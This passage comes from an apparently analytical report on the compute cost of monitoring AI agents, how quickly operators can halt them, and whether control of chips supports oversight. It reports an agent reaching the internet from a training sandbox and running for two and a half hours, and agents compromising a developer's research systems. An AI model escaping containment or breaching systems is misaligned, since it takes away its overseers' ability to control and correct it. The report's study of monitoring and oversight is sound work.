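| 20 million tokens a day, Couch's rates | 170 | 200 | 260 |
| Leading models, 1–5 kilowatt-hours a workday | 125–625 | 150–750 | 190–940 |

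These increases are small next to the uncertainty about the agents' own power use. With 10 gigawatts at the end of 2026, leading models could do 1.6% to 8% of knowledge work without monitoring and 1.3% to 6.7% with a 20% monitoring overhead. If agent capacity grows 2.6- to 4.6-fold a year, a 20% overhead would delay agents reaching any given share of the work by six to ten weeks, and a 50% overhead by three to five months.

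### Who pays for monitoring when chips are scarce

An OpenAI spokesperson said that the 20% figure comes from internal research and that the company will not pass the cost on to customers, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. OpenAI has not disclosed what share of its computing it monitors, so the total cost to the company is unknown. Anthropic charged Claude Code subscribers for the extra tokens that auto mode uses until August 2026.

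Monitoring costs a provider more when its chips are fully booked. Suppose a provider has a 70% gross margin and monitoring adds 20% to the computing it needs. If it has idle chips, monitoring costs 6 cents per dollar of sales. If customers would otherwise use every chip, monitoring takes up a sixth of the provider's capacity, and it loses 17 cents of every dollar it could have made in sales. In this example, a chip shortage nearly triples the financial incentive to monitor less.

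Oversight would add $4 to a workday that uses $20 of tokens. That hardly matters to an employer who would otherwise pay an engineer $960 a day, but it could determine whether an agent is worth using for work that a person does for $30 a day.

How willing customers are to pay for a check probably depends on whom it protects. Auto mode stops accidents that would hurt the customer. Among sessions flagged by a safety system, Anthropic found serious harm that the user had not asked for in 2.4% with auto mode and 6.3% with manual approval. Users chose their own mode, so other differences between the two groups may explain part of the gap. Companies that used auto mode also completed about 25% more code changes. Willison agrees that it is better than constant approval prompts, but notes that it still let through 11% of the dangerous commands. Checks for signs that a model is working against its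 developer mostly protect the developer and the public. A provider could charge less by dropping these checks, so competition would tend to push providers to drop them unless customers, insurers or governments insisted on keeping them.

Monitoring customers' agents also raises a privacy problem that monitoring a company's own research does not. Some business customers pay for an arrangement in which OpenAI keeps none of their data. OpenAI proposes to have its systems analyze this traffic without staff access, then discard the content and keep only narrow signals about abuse. OpenAI's reviewers would then have little to look at when the systems flagged something, so the customer's own staff would have to do most of the review.

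### How fast people can respond

OpenAI allows 30 minutes for a decision, which is a long time for an agent. At one step every 20 seconds, an agent takes 90 steps in that time, and if it works five times as fast as a person, it does two and a half hours of human work. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online*, reported that an agent reached the internet from a training sandbox and ran for two and a half hours, enough for about 450 steps at that rate.

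OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that tracks every research job in which a model produces output and can halt any of them within 35 seconds of a decision to do so. The models also stop if the system fails. Nearly all of the remaining delay in stopping an agent comes from noticing the problem and deciding what to do.

Companies could avoid the delay by pausing every flagged agent until someone reviews the flag. This would waste almost no computing power. In the example with 100 million agents, 100,000 flags a day would each pause one agent for half an hour, so about one agent in 16,000 would be idle at any moment. Even with a flag rate of 10% a day, fewer than 1% of agents would be idle if reviewers kept up. More would be idle when many agents depend on one another's work, because one pause can hold up the whole team.

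### Whether control of chips helps with oversight

Governments that want to know what agents are doing could start by tracking the chips they run on. Agents need a lot of chips, and the largest data centers show up in permits and satellite images. Five companies hold most of the world's AI computing power, so a rule that bound only them would cover most agents.

Heim and colleagues proposed in *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) that cloud providers keep records for regulators, verify what their customers do and act against violations. For agents, though, the company that serves the model usually knows more than the cloud provider, because it handles every token the agents read and write, while the cloud provider can see how many chips a customer rents and for how long. Cloud providers' checks on customers would matter most where a customer runs its own copy of an open model on rented chips.

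Ord's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) considers what happens if AI progress comes to depend more on the computing power used to run models than on that used to train them. Limits on training compute would then lose much of their force. But published or stolen weights would also be less dangerous, because few people would have enough chips to run many capable copies. Only a few companies could run a million agents on today's best models, because that would take 370 to 1,900 megawatts, and even New Carlisle, the largest running site, has 1,037 megawatts for its computing hardware.

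An inspector who knew only a site's power use could say little about how many agents it was running, because the possible number varies more than 50-fold with the model, chip and context length. A 100-megawatt site could serve about 3 million agents running DeepSeek V4 Pro on GB300s with short contexts, 700,000 with long contexts, 130,000 on H200s, or 53,000 to 270,000 running today's top models. The same chips could also be training a model or answering chat questions. Power data could therefore set an upper limit on the number of agents, and knowing the type of chip would tighten that limit, but counting the agents would require access to the provider's records.

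OpenAI's restrictions in the summer of 2026 show how a rule about one model can leave total computing unchanged. On July 20, after learning that agents had compromised its research systems, OpenAI shut down the service that ran code for training and later restored it with tighter limits. Computing for reinforcement learning fell sharply. The company also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the models it planned to release next and kept its largest planned run on hold. On August 7, after tests suggested that Astra might be able to carry out critical cyberattacks, OpenAI restricted Astra to its most secure research environments.

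In the following week, the number of chips assigned to Astra-class models in the training workloads OpenAI analyzed fell by 59.2%, while the number assigned to other models rose by 17.2%. OpenAI calculates that the increase offset about 85% of the fall. These percentages imply that Astra-class models had been using about a quarter of the chips and that the total fell by only about 2%, so researchers evidently had other work ready to run on the freed chips.

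The evidence covers only training workloads at one company over one week, but the same thing would probably happen with deployed agents during a shortage. If a regulator barred one model from unsupervised work, customers and providers would move the chips to the next best model. The ban could still be worthwhile if the other models were safer or easier to monitor. In OpenAI's case, moving work to less capable models was a reasonable result because the concern was about what Astra in particular could do. But a rule meant to slow the overall growth of agent work would have to limit the chips or cover every model above some level of ability.

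Either method is harder to apply to open models, because anyone with suitable hardware can run them. A million agents running DeepSeek V4 Pro at the June benchmark's rates would need about 250 GB300 racks, which could be spread over dozens of ordinary data centers. Smaller models can run on less specialized equipment. At 17 agents per H100, as in the *KAIROS* experiments, a million agents would need about 59,000 H100s, or 0.14% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2026. A business could run one agent on its own server, as Luo and colleagues did, using about as much electricity as a small space heater.

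Agents on scattered hardware would be less capable than the best ones, but they tend to catch up on any particular job. A million agents as good as today's best now need hundreds of megawatts. If the computing needed for a given level of performance falls even half as fast as the price of that performance has, they would need a few tens of megawatts within about two years. Control over large sites therefore lets governments oversee each new generation of agents for a few years at most. After that, oversight would depend on the people and companies that run the agents.
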